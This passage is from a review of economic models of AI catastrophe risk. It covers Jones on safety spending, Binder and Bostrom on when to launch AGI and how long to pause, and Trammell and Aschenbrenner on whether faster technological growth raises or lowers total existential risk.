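Jones's model leaves out this difficulty because the risk depends only on the total amount spent, so the same total works equally well over 5 years or 20. The same kind of assumption earlier let the planner finish a safety programme in eighteen months. In the paper, Jones does not suggest how to spend the money. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it "straightforward" to justify spending $100 billion, about a third of 1 percent of GDP, and then asks which strategies would be effective.

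If spending doubled every year from $100 million, it would take ten years, the whole of Jones's baseline period, to reach $100 billion. Total spending over those years would be about $200 billion, less than 1 percent of one year's American GDP. A field that can grow no faster than this could not use 15.8 percent of GDP within that period, however large the risk.

But even a small reduction in extinction risk would justify spending $100 billion on safety. At $10 million per life, the spending would have to save 10,000 American lives in expectation, which means lowering the risk by 0.003 percentage points. In Jones's baseline it would fall short, lowering the risk by only about 0.001 points, because the first dollars are hardly more effective than later ones.

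The best budget was zero without diminishing returns, but strongly diminishing returns would change that. Suppose that spending 10 percent of GDP a year for ten years still eliminates half of the removable risk, but that each year's progress is proportional to spending raised to the power 0.3, the exponent Cook and Corlouer used. With an initial risk of 1 percent and all ten years of costs included, the planner should then spend about 0.36 percent of GDP a year, or $110 billion, which eliminates 23 percent of the removable risk. So the difficulty of using large sums is a good argument against spending trillions, but it can strengthen the case for spending much more than the world does now.

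Some kinds of safety spending could also grow faster than the number of researchers. DT Next mentions computing power, which a laboratory can buy more quickly than it can train people. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its progress dramatically. The cost would then be mostly lost output, as it was during the pandemic, and society could incur it almost immediately. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect the pace of AI development, which makes safety spending hard to separate from the choice of how fast to go. In Jones's model, the date of AI's arrival is fixed, so the planner cannot make that choice.

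## When to launch AGI: Binder and Bostrom

Suppose the planner chooses only when to launch AGI. Safety research continues at its own pace, so launching becomes less dangerous every year, but each year of waiting also has a downside. Economists call this a stopping problem because the planner repeatedly decides whether to keep waiting, and nobody can undo a launch.

### Binder's rule

The simplest version is a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom lists among the forerunners of his own. Binder's planner cares only about the probability that humanity ends up with aligned AGI. If the planner launches at time t, there is a probability p(t) that the system causes extinction. Until then, humanity faces a yearly extinction hazard μ from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which aligned AGI would end. Success requires surviving until the launch and then surviving the launch itself:

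probability of success = e^(−μt) × (1 − p(t)).

If safety work makes p fall at a proportional rate a, another year of waiting lowers the launch risk by a × p. It also brings a chance μ of extinction from something else, which matters only in the cases where the launch would have gone well. The planner should therefore wait as long as

a × p > μ × (1 − p),

and launch when p has fallen to μ/(a + μ). With launch risk falling 10 percent a year and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, that is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent.

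A planner who starts with a launch risk of 30 percent would wait 34 years. Other causes have a 3.4 percent chance of ending humanity in that time, but waiting raises the overall chance of success from 70 to 96 percent. However dangerous AGI is, the planner eventually launches it, because a constant background hazard makes extinction certain without AGI and launching offers some chance of escape.

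McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, proposes a simpler test, that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined. Binder's condition shows that the answer also depends on how fast the risk from AI falls. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone but that chance falls by only 0.1 percent a year, waiting gains nothing if the background risk is also 0.1 percent a year.

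Someone who fears other losses besides human extinction would launch sooner. By the same rule, a government that puts its own chance of destruction at 1 percent a year would launch at a 9 percent risk. Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire, by lowering the risk to a level that such a government accepts but humanity should not. In the model itself, the technique does no harm, because the government would have launched at 9 percent anyway. The warning applies when something else, such as a treaty, would have stopped the government in the meantime.

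### Adding discounting and a better life

Binder's planner doesn't care how long success takes or how people live until then. To include both, let flow utility be u₀ before AGI and u₁ after a successful launch, and let the planner discount at a rate ρ. The hazard μ is now any yearly risk of death that AGI would end. Launching at time T is worth

(1 − e^(−(ρ+μ)T)) × u₀/(ρ+μ) + e^(−(ρ+μ)T) × (1 − p) × u₁/ρ.

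The first part is the welfare people enjoy before the launch, and the second is the expected welfare after it. One more year of waiting adds a year of ordinary life, u₀, and raises the chance of a good launch by a × p. It also costs a fraction ρ + μ of the launch's expected value, through postponement and through deaths in the meantime. At the best date, the gain equals the cost:

u₀ + a × p × u₁/ρ = (ρ + μ) × (1 − p) × u₁/ρ.

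Multiplying by ρ/u₁ and writing r for u₀/u₁, the ratio of present to post-AGI utility, gives the risk at which the planner should launch:

p* = (ρ + μ − ρr)/(a + ρ + μ).

When ρ = 0, this reduces to Binder's rule. The next table uses a discount rate of 2 percent, launch risk that falls 10 percent a year, and the earlier utility functions, in which a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption.

| Case | Largest acceptable risk if it is now or never | Launch risk when the planner can wait | Wait from a 30% risk |
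|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2, unlimited consumption | 14.3% | 2.4% | 25 years |
| Log utility, 55 times the consumption | 40% | 6.7% | 15 years |
| γ = 2, unlimited consumption, AGI ends a 1% yearly death risk | 43% | 9.9% | 11 years |

The option to wait multiplies the now-or-never cutoff by (ρ + μ)/(a + ρ + μ), which is one-sixth in the first two rows. Cutoffs like those in *The AI Dilemma* are therefore far too high when safety is still improving this fast.

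In the first row, launching immediately gives a welfare of 245, never launching gives 300, and launching after 25 years gives 325. The exact date matters little. Launching ten years too early lowers welfare by about 5 units, while launching ten years too late lowers it by only about 2.

The third row depends on whose deaths count. If the planner cares mainly that humanity continues, ordinary deaths count for much less, as Jones's medical gains do. If the planner counts only people now alive, μ includes every death from cancer or old age, so waiting does much more harm.

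### AGI as surgery

Bostrom takes that second view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks which launch date would be best for people who already exist. Philosophers call this standpoint person-affecting. He sets aside future generations, the welfare of AIs and other matters he considers too exotic for a first analysis.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will do so eventually. The patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon, though not for too long. Bostrom prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which critics of AI companies have compared to building AGI, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without AGI.

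His first model is a choice between launching now and never launching. People have an average of 40 years left to live. If AGI succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which works out at about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if the risk of extinction is below 97 percent. If AGI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

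### How long to wait

Bostrom then lets the launch risk fall over time and adds considerations one at a time. The table shows how long it is best to wait before launching when the risk falls by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
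| 3% discount rate | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after AGI | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing value of extra life | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait in the second row because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that AGI would add. At this rate of safety progress, discounting instead shortens the wait once life after AGI is more than about 23 percent better than life now, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. Even if life after AGI were infinitely good, the planner would wait while the risk exceeded 34 percent, because waiting would improve the odds of reaching that life.

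The last row accounts for most people's unwillingness to take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom measures welfare in quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year by how good it is, and raises a person's discounted total to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Someone with these preferences would accept the coin flip only if heads multiplied their remaining life by more than about 2.6. This curvature applies to the amount of life a person gets, so it is not comparable with γ, which applies to consumption.

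The speed of safety progress matters at least as much as any of these refinements. The results below come from the model that includes all the refinements.

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 days | 1.9 years | 123 years | 49.9% |
| 1% | 4 days | 4.4 years | 32 years | 48% |
| 10% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 21% |
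| 50% | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years | 4.2% |
| 90% | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.3% |

A short wait is enough when safety improves quickly, and waiting is mostly pointless when safety barely improves, unless the risk is extreme. Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest, but launching after a modest delay can still be dangerous. If safety improves by 1 percent a year, the planner in the third column waits four years and then launches with a 48 percent chance that everyone dies.

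### Too many deaths in the first years

These launch risks are far above the 2.4 percent that the first planner accepted, mainly because of the death rate. Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death risk, μ, of one-fortieth, or 2.5 percent a year. The formula for p* then gives 19 percent for γ = 2 and 23 percent for log utility, so the disagreement about how much people value extra consumption, which dominated Jones's results, hardly matters.

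But 2.5 percent is too high for the near future. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. In the model, about 200 million die in the first year of waiting. The average of 40 years may be right, but most of those deaths will come decades from now, when today's young people are old. To decide whether to wait five or ten years, the planner needs the number of people who will die in those years.

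Using the actual death rate makes the best wait much longer. In the life-years model with risk falling 10 percent a year, the planner should launch when risk reaches about 6 percent instead of 19 percent. If risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is about 11 years instead of 8 months, though the 11 years should be slightly shorter because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. The correction is smaller with discounting and a doubled quality of life. The wait then rises from 6.7 to 11 years if risk starts at 50 percent, and from zero to 2.3 years if it starts at 20 percent.

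A single death rate also hides a conflict between the old and the young. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after AGI, so if only life-years count, they have no reason to accept any launch risk until ageing sets in. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should want to launch at a 48 percent risk.

Bostrom discusses this conflict but does not quantify it. He argues that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and cannot wait as long for better odds. The argument would reverse if 70 years were a full life and further years added little, because then mainly the young would have something to lose. Bostrom rejects that idea as a confusion between old age and the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients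 aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

### Build quickly, then pause

So far, the planner could launch at any time. Since nobody has a full AGI system yet, Bostrom separates the years before one exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers could then study the system itself instead of its predecessors, run it in confined settings, and use its abilities to help with the research. Progress would slow again after they made the easiest discoveries.

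In one set of scenarios, risk falls by 5 percent a year until AGI exists. After that, it falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent from then on. The table shows the best length of pause once the system is ready. The top row gives the risk of launching today.

| When AGI becomes possible | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
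|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1 month | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

The same few pause lengths recur because the planner stops waiting when progress slows, and Bostrom assumes that it slows at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. If the phase of 25 percent progress lasted three years instead of one, the best pause in the second row for a 50 percent risk would be about three years. The model gives a good reason to pause while researchers are learning quickly from a finished system, but its pause lengths are largely assumptions, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

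If the planner can also speed up the arrival of AGI, hurrying is often best. Suppose the risk today is 20 percent and AGI would normally take five years. The planner should build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Five years of safety research before AGI exists would remove only 23 percent of the risk, while the first 1.3 years of research on the actual system would remove 48 percent. If the risk is 80 percent, the planner should no longer hurry, because the research done before AGI is then worth waiting for too.

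This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on researchers learning as much from the finished system after a rush as they would after five or twenty years of preparation. If they need that preparation to know what to test, rushing would waste part of the rapid phase. Nobody has measured how much faster safety research would go with a real AGI to study, so the case for the late pause is stronger than the case for hurrying before it.

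The pause should be shorter if systems close to AGI make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, and longer if medicine advances without AGI. If death rates fell to the level of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI became possible, the best pause for an 80 percent risk in the first row would grow from 6 to 18 years.

Bostrom's last model adds safety tests. The planner does not know how dangerous the finished system is and considers seven risk levels between 1 and 99 percent equally likely. Whenever safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner launches early after a run of passes and waits longer after failures.

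In one scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. In another, where AGI is possible now, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. Welfare rises by less than 4 percent in every scenario, partly because Bostrom assumes rather crude tests. A planner who fixes the launch date in advance cannot use the test results.

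### The missing future generations

Most published criticism concerns the decision to count only people now alive. On the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that even those people want things the calculation leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Oliver Habryka argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality, and that humanity would then probably have died out long ago.

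Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He treats it as one of several ethical theories that each get some weight in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to work out what each implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they serve current citizens than as if they weigh all possible future people equally. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but pointed out that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

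Habryka's distinction matters because even a little concern for the future makes the best wait before launch much longer. Another commenter reran the life-years model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch drops from 19 to 6 percent. The same commenter found a misprint in the paper, which lists one wait as 14.3 years when the formula gives 31.4.

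How much people care about future generations is hard to establish. One defender of the paper cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Low birth rates are weak evidence, since someone can want humanity to continue without wanting more children. The survey is better evidence against giving future generations overwhelming weight, but the rerun model needs that weight to equal only a tenth of a person's life expectancy.

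Another objection concerns a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A critic replied that the first model would then justify killing 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the 97 percent figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that the later models include more of what matters. He added that actively killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even when the expected outcomes are the same.

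### Consent, worse outcomes and other cures

A surgeon needs the patient's permission. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it shocking that Bostrom does not mention consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone launches AGI. Bostrom had told Kulveit that analysing the options can help a patient decide without taking the decision away. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't settle who decides for people who would refuse the launch.

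*Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a short commentary on the paper, adds that some outcomes could be worse than extinction, such as a permanent victory for one's worst political enemies. The formula for p* can include such outcomes. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the planner should wait until the risk is half as high before launching. With γ = 2 and unlimited consumption, the launch risk would fall from 2.4 to 1.2 percent and the wait would grow by seven years.

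Other critics asked why AGI should be the only way to live longer. One complained that Bostrom models eight schedules of safety progress but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without AGI. Others proposed cryonics, which preserves the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either life-extending medicine or cryonics would justify a longer wait. But he thinks cryonics faces formidable social obstacles and that research on ageing has been slow. If AI short of AGI speeds up that research, he sees this as another reason to start any pause as late as possible.

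### How a pause could backfire

A planner without rivals can pause at will, but Bostrom warns that real attempts to pause could do more harm than good. Pausing too early might use up the public's patience before the dangerous moment arrives. Work might move to secret programmes, the military or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that progress jumps when the pause ends. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the pause, or a temporary pause might become a permanent ban.

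He considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any such lead is a few months at most, which is shorter than many of the pauses that are optimal in his model. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, but would carry more of the dangers he lists. If two countries are level, he suggests that both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest computing centres are idle.

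One commenter answered the list point by point, arguing that many of its entries, such as secret work or continuing progress in algorithms, describe failed pauses, and that a successful pause would cover chips and algorithms too. The commenter added that the world controls nuclear material without global totalitarianism, and that large data centres are no harder to control at present. These replies are strongest against the claim that a pause must end badly, which Bostrom does not make. They do not show that governments would achieve a successful pause, and a planner comparing a pause with an early launch would have to include the chance that the pause fails. Bostrom does not estimate that chance in any of his models, and he says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

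## Whether slower progress is safer: Trammell and Aschenbrenner

In Binder's and Bostrom's models, AGI becomes safer while the planner waits, because safety research continues during the delay. But nuclear weapons and other dangers already exist, and a society that stops developing technology may also stop getting better at containing them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner examine whether slower progress in technology as a whole, not just AI, makes humanity more or less likely to survive in the long run. Their planner takes the pace of progress as given and chooses only how much consumption to give up for safety. They then work out how a change in that pace affects total risk.

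### Why richer societies buy more safety

The argument goes back to the draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2019. People in this model are either workers or scientists, and the planner assigns each group partly to consumption and partly to safety. The hazard rate is

δ = constant × C^ε / D^β,

where C is society's total consumption and D is its total output of safety, from laboratory containment to arms control treaties. The exponent ε sets how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β sets how strongly safety lowers it.

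If the economy doubles and safety keeps the same share of it, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). Aschenbrenner calls ε − β the scale effect. In his simulation ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, so each doubling raises the hazard by 7 percent. With a fixed safety share, the hazard would grow forever and catastrophe would be certain. Aschenbrenner suspects that the scale effect is positive, because danger seems to have grown over the past century even though society now spends a larger share of its output on safety, but he found no good data on that spending.

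The planner can reduce the risk by raising the share of workers in safety. If L is the value of humanity's future in years of current consumption, the best ratio of safety workers to consumption workers is βδL/(1 − εδL). With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a future worth 160 years of consumption, about 5 percent of workers should work on safety. If the future's value doubles to 320 years, the share rises to 10 percent. When γ is above 1, L grows with wealth, as the value of a year of life does, even if the planner cares little about the distant future.

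The table shows when humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely.

| Scale effect | Fixed safety share | Planner with γ of 1 or less | Planner with γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (ε below β) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moderately positive | No | No | Yes |
| Very large | No | No | No |

In the last row, a growing population adds to the danger faster than research can reduce it, even if nearly everyone works on safety. This happens when (ε − β)/β is greater than the percentage by which ideas eventually raise output per person when the population grows by 1 percent. Published estimates of that percentage range from 0.5 to 2. At 0.5, an ε of 0.75 and a β just under 0.5 would doom humanity. Aschenbrenner found this case "surprisingly possible" but set it aside because no policy could change the outcome.

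In his simulation of the middle row, with γ at 1.5, humanity has a 19.3 percent chance of long-run survival. Doubling population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year for thirty years makes the economy permanently larger and raises that chance to 20.8 percent. The hazard is higher at first, but people get rich and move into safety work sooner. A temporary boom, in which population grows by 2 percent a year for forty years and then not at all for the next forty, lowers the chance of survival by about 0.17 percentage points. People run the extra risk without ending up any richer.

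People living through the lasting acceleration could observe the hazard for centuries and see only that faster growth had raised it. Aschenbrenner admits that this makes the prediction hard to test.

The philosopher David Thorstad made a more basic objection, described in *Summary: High risk, low reward*. In the draft, danger comes from consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. A society could consume less without making its pathogens or AI systems any safer.

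### Less time at each dangerous level

By 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner had a new model in which the hazard depends directly on the level of technology, A. They believe this answers Thorstad. If δ(A) is the hazard at each level, the cumulative hazard over all future time is

H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ [δ(A)/speed] dA,

where speed is the amount by which technology advances each year. The first integral adds up the danger year by year, and the second adds it up level by level. Each level contributes its hazard multiplied by the time society spends there, so passing through a level twice as fast halves its contribution.

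For example, suppose today's technology carries a hazard of 0.5 percent a year and lasts for 20 years. The next level carries 2 percent a year, also for 20 years, and after that the world is safe. The cumulative hazard is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, which gives a 39 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Time at each level | Risk in the first 20 years | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years, then 20 years | 10% | 39% |
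| 10 years, then 20 years | 22% | 36% |
| 20 years, then 10 years | 10% | 26% |
| 10 years, then 10 years | 22% | 22% |

The second plan brings the more dangerous technology forward by ten years. It more than doubles the risk in the first 20 years, yet total risk falls because society spends less time at the first level and no more time at the second. A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that speeding up is wise if the hazard has yet to reach a high peak. In this model, the height of the peak doesn't change the conclusion, as long as society must eventually cross it. The height matters a lot to people who care mostly about the next 20 years, and in slides for a 2025 talk Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow down.

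Stopping at either level would make catastrophe certain, because a constant hazard adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to relive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century, and with enough repetitions one of them would end in catastrophe.

However, the argument for faster progress assumes that a safe level of technology exists. If every future level is dangerous, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Technology has probably made the world more dangerous so far, and the equation includes no mechanism that would change that.

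### How the planner bends the curve

To supply a reason, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can trade consumption for safety. Technology A is now the most that society could consume, and the planner picks the fraction x that it does consume, so C = xA. Giving up consumption might mean paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but dangerous process. The hazard is

δ = constant × A^α × x^β,

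where α measures how much more dangerous the world becomes as technology advances, and β now measures how much the sacrifices help. They assume that β is larger than α. Society can then lower the hazard by keeping consumption constant and spending all the gains from progress on safety. They also assume that β is above 1, which gives safety spending diminishing returns.

A 1 percent rise in consumption is worth C × u′(C), or C^(1−γ), per percentage point. It raises the hazard by β percent, and the cost of that is βδV, where V is the expected welfare of everyone from now on. The planner sets the two equal, which gives

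δ = C^(1−γ)/(βV).

This is the hazard the planner will accept. While people are poor, it exceeds the hazard their technology creates, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the actual hazard rises as technology advances. Later the planner starts cutting x, and the outcome depends on γ.

When γ is above 1, utility and V both have a ceiling. As consumption grows, the tolerated hazard falls in proportion to C^−(γ−1). It halves whenever consumption doubles if γ = 2, or quadruples if γ = 1.5. The hazard eventually falls exponentially, so the cumulative hazard is finite and humanity may survive.

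With log utility, V grows steadily without limit and the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t. This is not quite fast enough, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so catastrophe is still certain. With γ below 1, the value of the future grows about as fast as the value of extra consumption, and the hazard settles at a constant level.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economists' term for something that rises and then falls as countries get richer. In their illustration, γ is 1.5, the discount rate and the growth rate of technology are both 2 percent, α is 1 and β is 2. With these values, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks at just under 0.2 percent about 25 years from now. Humanity's chance of surviving from today onward is 65 percent.

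The fall is very slow. Once the planner is trading consumption for safety, the hazard eventually declines at a rate of

(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

times the growth rate of technology. That is 0.4 percent a year here, so halving the hazard takes more than 170 years. Consumption grows by only 0.8 percent a year, because safety absorbs the rest of the gains.

Slow growth can reduce the chance of survival to zero. If technology grew in proportion to t^k, where t is time, the hazard would fall fast enough for survival to be possible only if k exceeded the reciprocal of the fraction above, which is 5 with these parameters.

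Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate the effect of technology jumping ahead by ten years today, a 22 percent improvement in all technology. Society would skip a decade of danger, but its chance of survival would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points. Lowering the hazard by 2.6 percent at every future date would raise it by the same amount. So even where faster progress helps, a small but lasting improvement in safety could achieve the same benefit with far fewer resources. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly concludes from models of this kind that safety may deserve more attention than faster growth as societies get richer.

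The simulated planner makes no sacrifice for safety until the hazard peaks, a result Trammell and Aschenbrenner call potentially unappealing. The planner waits because even the first dollar spent on safety has only a limited effect, which also explains the zero budgets in Jones's model. If the first dollar were extremely effective, safety spending would begin earlier, but the long-run result would be the same.

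### When progress itself is the danger

The results so far are about state risk. If the danger comes from each new advance, spending less time at each level may not reduce it. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, made this point using Bostrom's picture of technology as an urn of balls, a few of them deadly. Faster growth means drawing the balls sooner, but it does not change how many deadly ones come out.

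Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover this case by multiplying the hazard by speed^ζ. Since the time needed for a given advance is proportional to 1/speed, the risk per advance is proportional to speed^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, the pace doesn't affect total risk, as with the urn. If ζ is below 1, faster progress is safer. If ζ is above 1, trying several risky things at once is more dangerous than trying them one after another, and faster progress raises total risk.

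A planner who responds to the danger can change these conditions. When progress speeds up, the planner sees a higher hazard and spends more on safety. Once the planner is already making sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5, so speed would not be dangerous even if step risk rose steeply with it. For example, if ζ is 2, doubling the speed would double the risk of each advance without a response, but would cut it by about a third with one.

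The planner gets this safety by cutting consumption by 43 percent for as long as the acceleration lasts. The result also depends on the assumption that one cut in consumption protects against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many laboratories are running. But it is wrong for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

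The response also occurs only if the planner is already giving up consumption, which in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation begins only in about 25 years. Before then, a small acceleration brings no extra safety spending, and faster progress is more dangerous for any ζ above 1. They describe their treatment of step risk as "in no sense a thorough study" and conclude only that acceleration could raise or lower that risk.

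### The safest speed

The paper's emphasis has changed between versions. In the abstract of the first 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner stated that acceleration typically decreases the risk of ever suffering a catastrophe. In a later 2024 abstract, they limited the claim to a "sector-neutral acceleration", which speeds up every technology equally. In the version of December 2025, updated in January 2026, they instead look for the growth rate of technology that minimises total risk, and conclude that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster progress makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it society has to choose between wealth and safety.

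The new version, as quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), explains why there can be a safest growth rate. If step risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation, faster growth raises step risk but lowers state risk. The safest growth rate is then finite, and it is above zero if there is any state risk.

In the two-level example, suppose that each of the two advances adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard at the original pace, and that ζ is 2. Doubling the speed then halves the state hazard from 0.5 to 0.25 and doubles the step hazard from 0.2 to 0.4.

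| Speed | State hazard | Step hazard | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.00 | 0.10 | 67% |
| Original | 0.50 | 0.20 | 50% |
| About 1.6 times | 0.32 | 0.32 | 47% |
| Double | 0.25 | 0.40 | 48% |
| Four times | 0.13 | 0.80 | 60% |

The safest speed, as a multiple of the original, is the square root of the ratio of the state hazard to the step hazard, here √(0.5/0.2), or about 1.6. If the state hazard were only a tenth as large, the safest speed would be half the original, and if it were zero, stopping would be safest.

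A safest speed above zero is therefore weak evidence about whether to speed up or slow down today. To decide, a planner has to know how large the two kinds of risk are and how steeply step risk rises with speed. The abstract gives no figure for the safest rate. 2PM nevertheless tells executives that society should express caution "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking". That advice does not follow from a model in which progress can be too fast.

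The distinction is especially important for AI. If AI is mainly a step risk, as suggested on the EA Forum, the case for speed has to rest on other dangers that better technology would reduce, as it does in Binder's model.

### Speeding up AI alone

Accelerating AI does not speed up every sector equally. AI capabilities could advance quickly while laws, disease monitoring and safety research improve at their old pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this matters, and say promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than speeding or slowing all research.

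Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up technology but not safety policy is fatal. Safety policy improves on a fixed schedule, so the hazard at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If technology grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls too slowly for the cumulative hazard to stay finite, and the chance of survival is zero.

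The same thing can happen in the two-level example if we ignore step risk and assume that independent safety work steadily lowers the hazard of both levels. The next table compares the original pace, with 20 years at each level, to double speed, with 10 years at each.

| Time for safety work to halve the hazards | Total risk at original pace | Total risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 39% | 22% |
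| 20 years | 19% | 15% |
| 10 years | 10% | 10% |
| 5 years | 4.1% | 5.3% |

Faster progress is safer if the independent safety work takes more than ten years to halve the hazards. If it takes less, slower progress is safer, because society has better protection by the time it reaches the more dangerous technology. Both paths become much safer as safety work speeds up, and in most of the table the rate of safety progress matters more than the pace of technology.

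This explains most of the disagreement with Binder and Bostrom. In their main examples, the danger of launching AGI falls by 10 percent a year while the planner waits, which halves it in under seven years. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, waiting improves nothing. The effect of a real delay would fall somewhere between the two, depending on how much safety work needs time and how much needs more advanced technology to study. Gan likewise finds that extra time helps only if safety research is productive enough.

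### When policy falls short

Expecting governments to respond as the planner does is also optimistic. Shulman and Thornley think governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh attributes this partly to future generations being unable to vote. Companies also profit from dangerous capabilities more easily than from protection against them. Leigh takes the latest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to mean that faster growth can raise or reduce risk, depending on how it affects protection.

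Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of acceleration, but reply that a policy failure would have to be severe and lasting to do so. They also think the usual estimate of about $100 million a year understates how much the world spends on existential safety. It leaves out the cost of regulations, and much of the work that prevents smaller disasters also reduces the risk of the largest ones.

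Aschenbrenner earlier argued that nobody can predict the institutions of the next few centuries, so the best policy might be a rough guide to what they will aim for. That is a reasonable way to study the very long run, but weak support for speeding up a particular technology now. If governments will impose strict rules at a fixed date, regardless of how rich people are by then, faster progress before that date only exposes people to more dangerous technology without protection.

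If policy never responds, stopping technological progress delays catastrophe considerably. Suppose today's hazard is 0.1 percent a year and continued progress raises it by 2 percent a year. Catastrophe is certain either way, but the expected time until it happens is about 130 years if progress continues and 1,000 years if it stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this possibility for planners with γ below 1, whose response is too weak to prevent catastrophe. Most people would want the extra 870 years, even though both outcomes are failures for someone who hopes humanity lasts forever.

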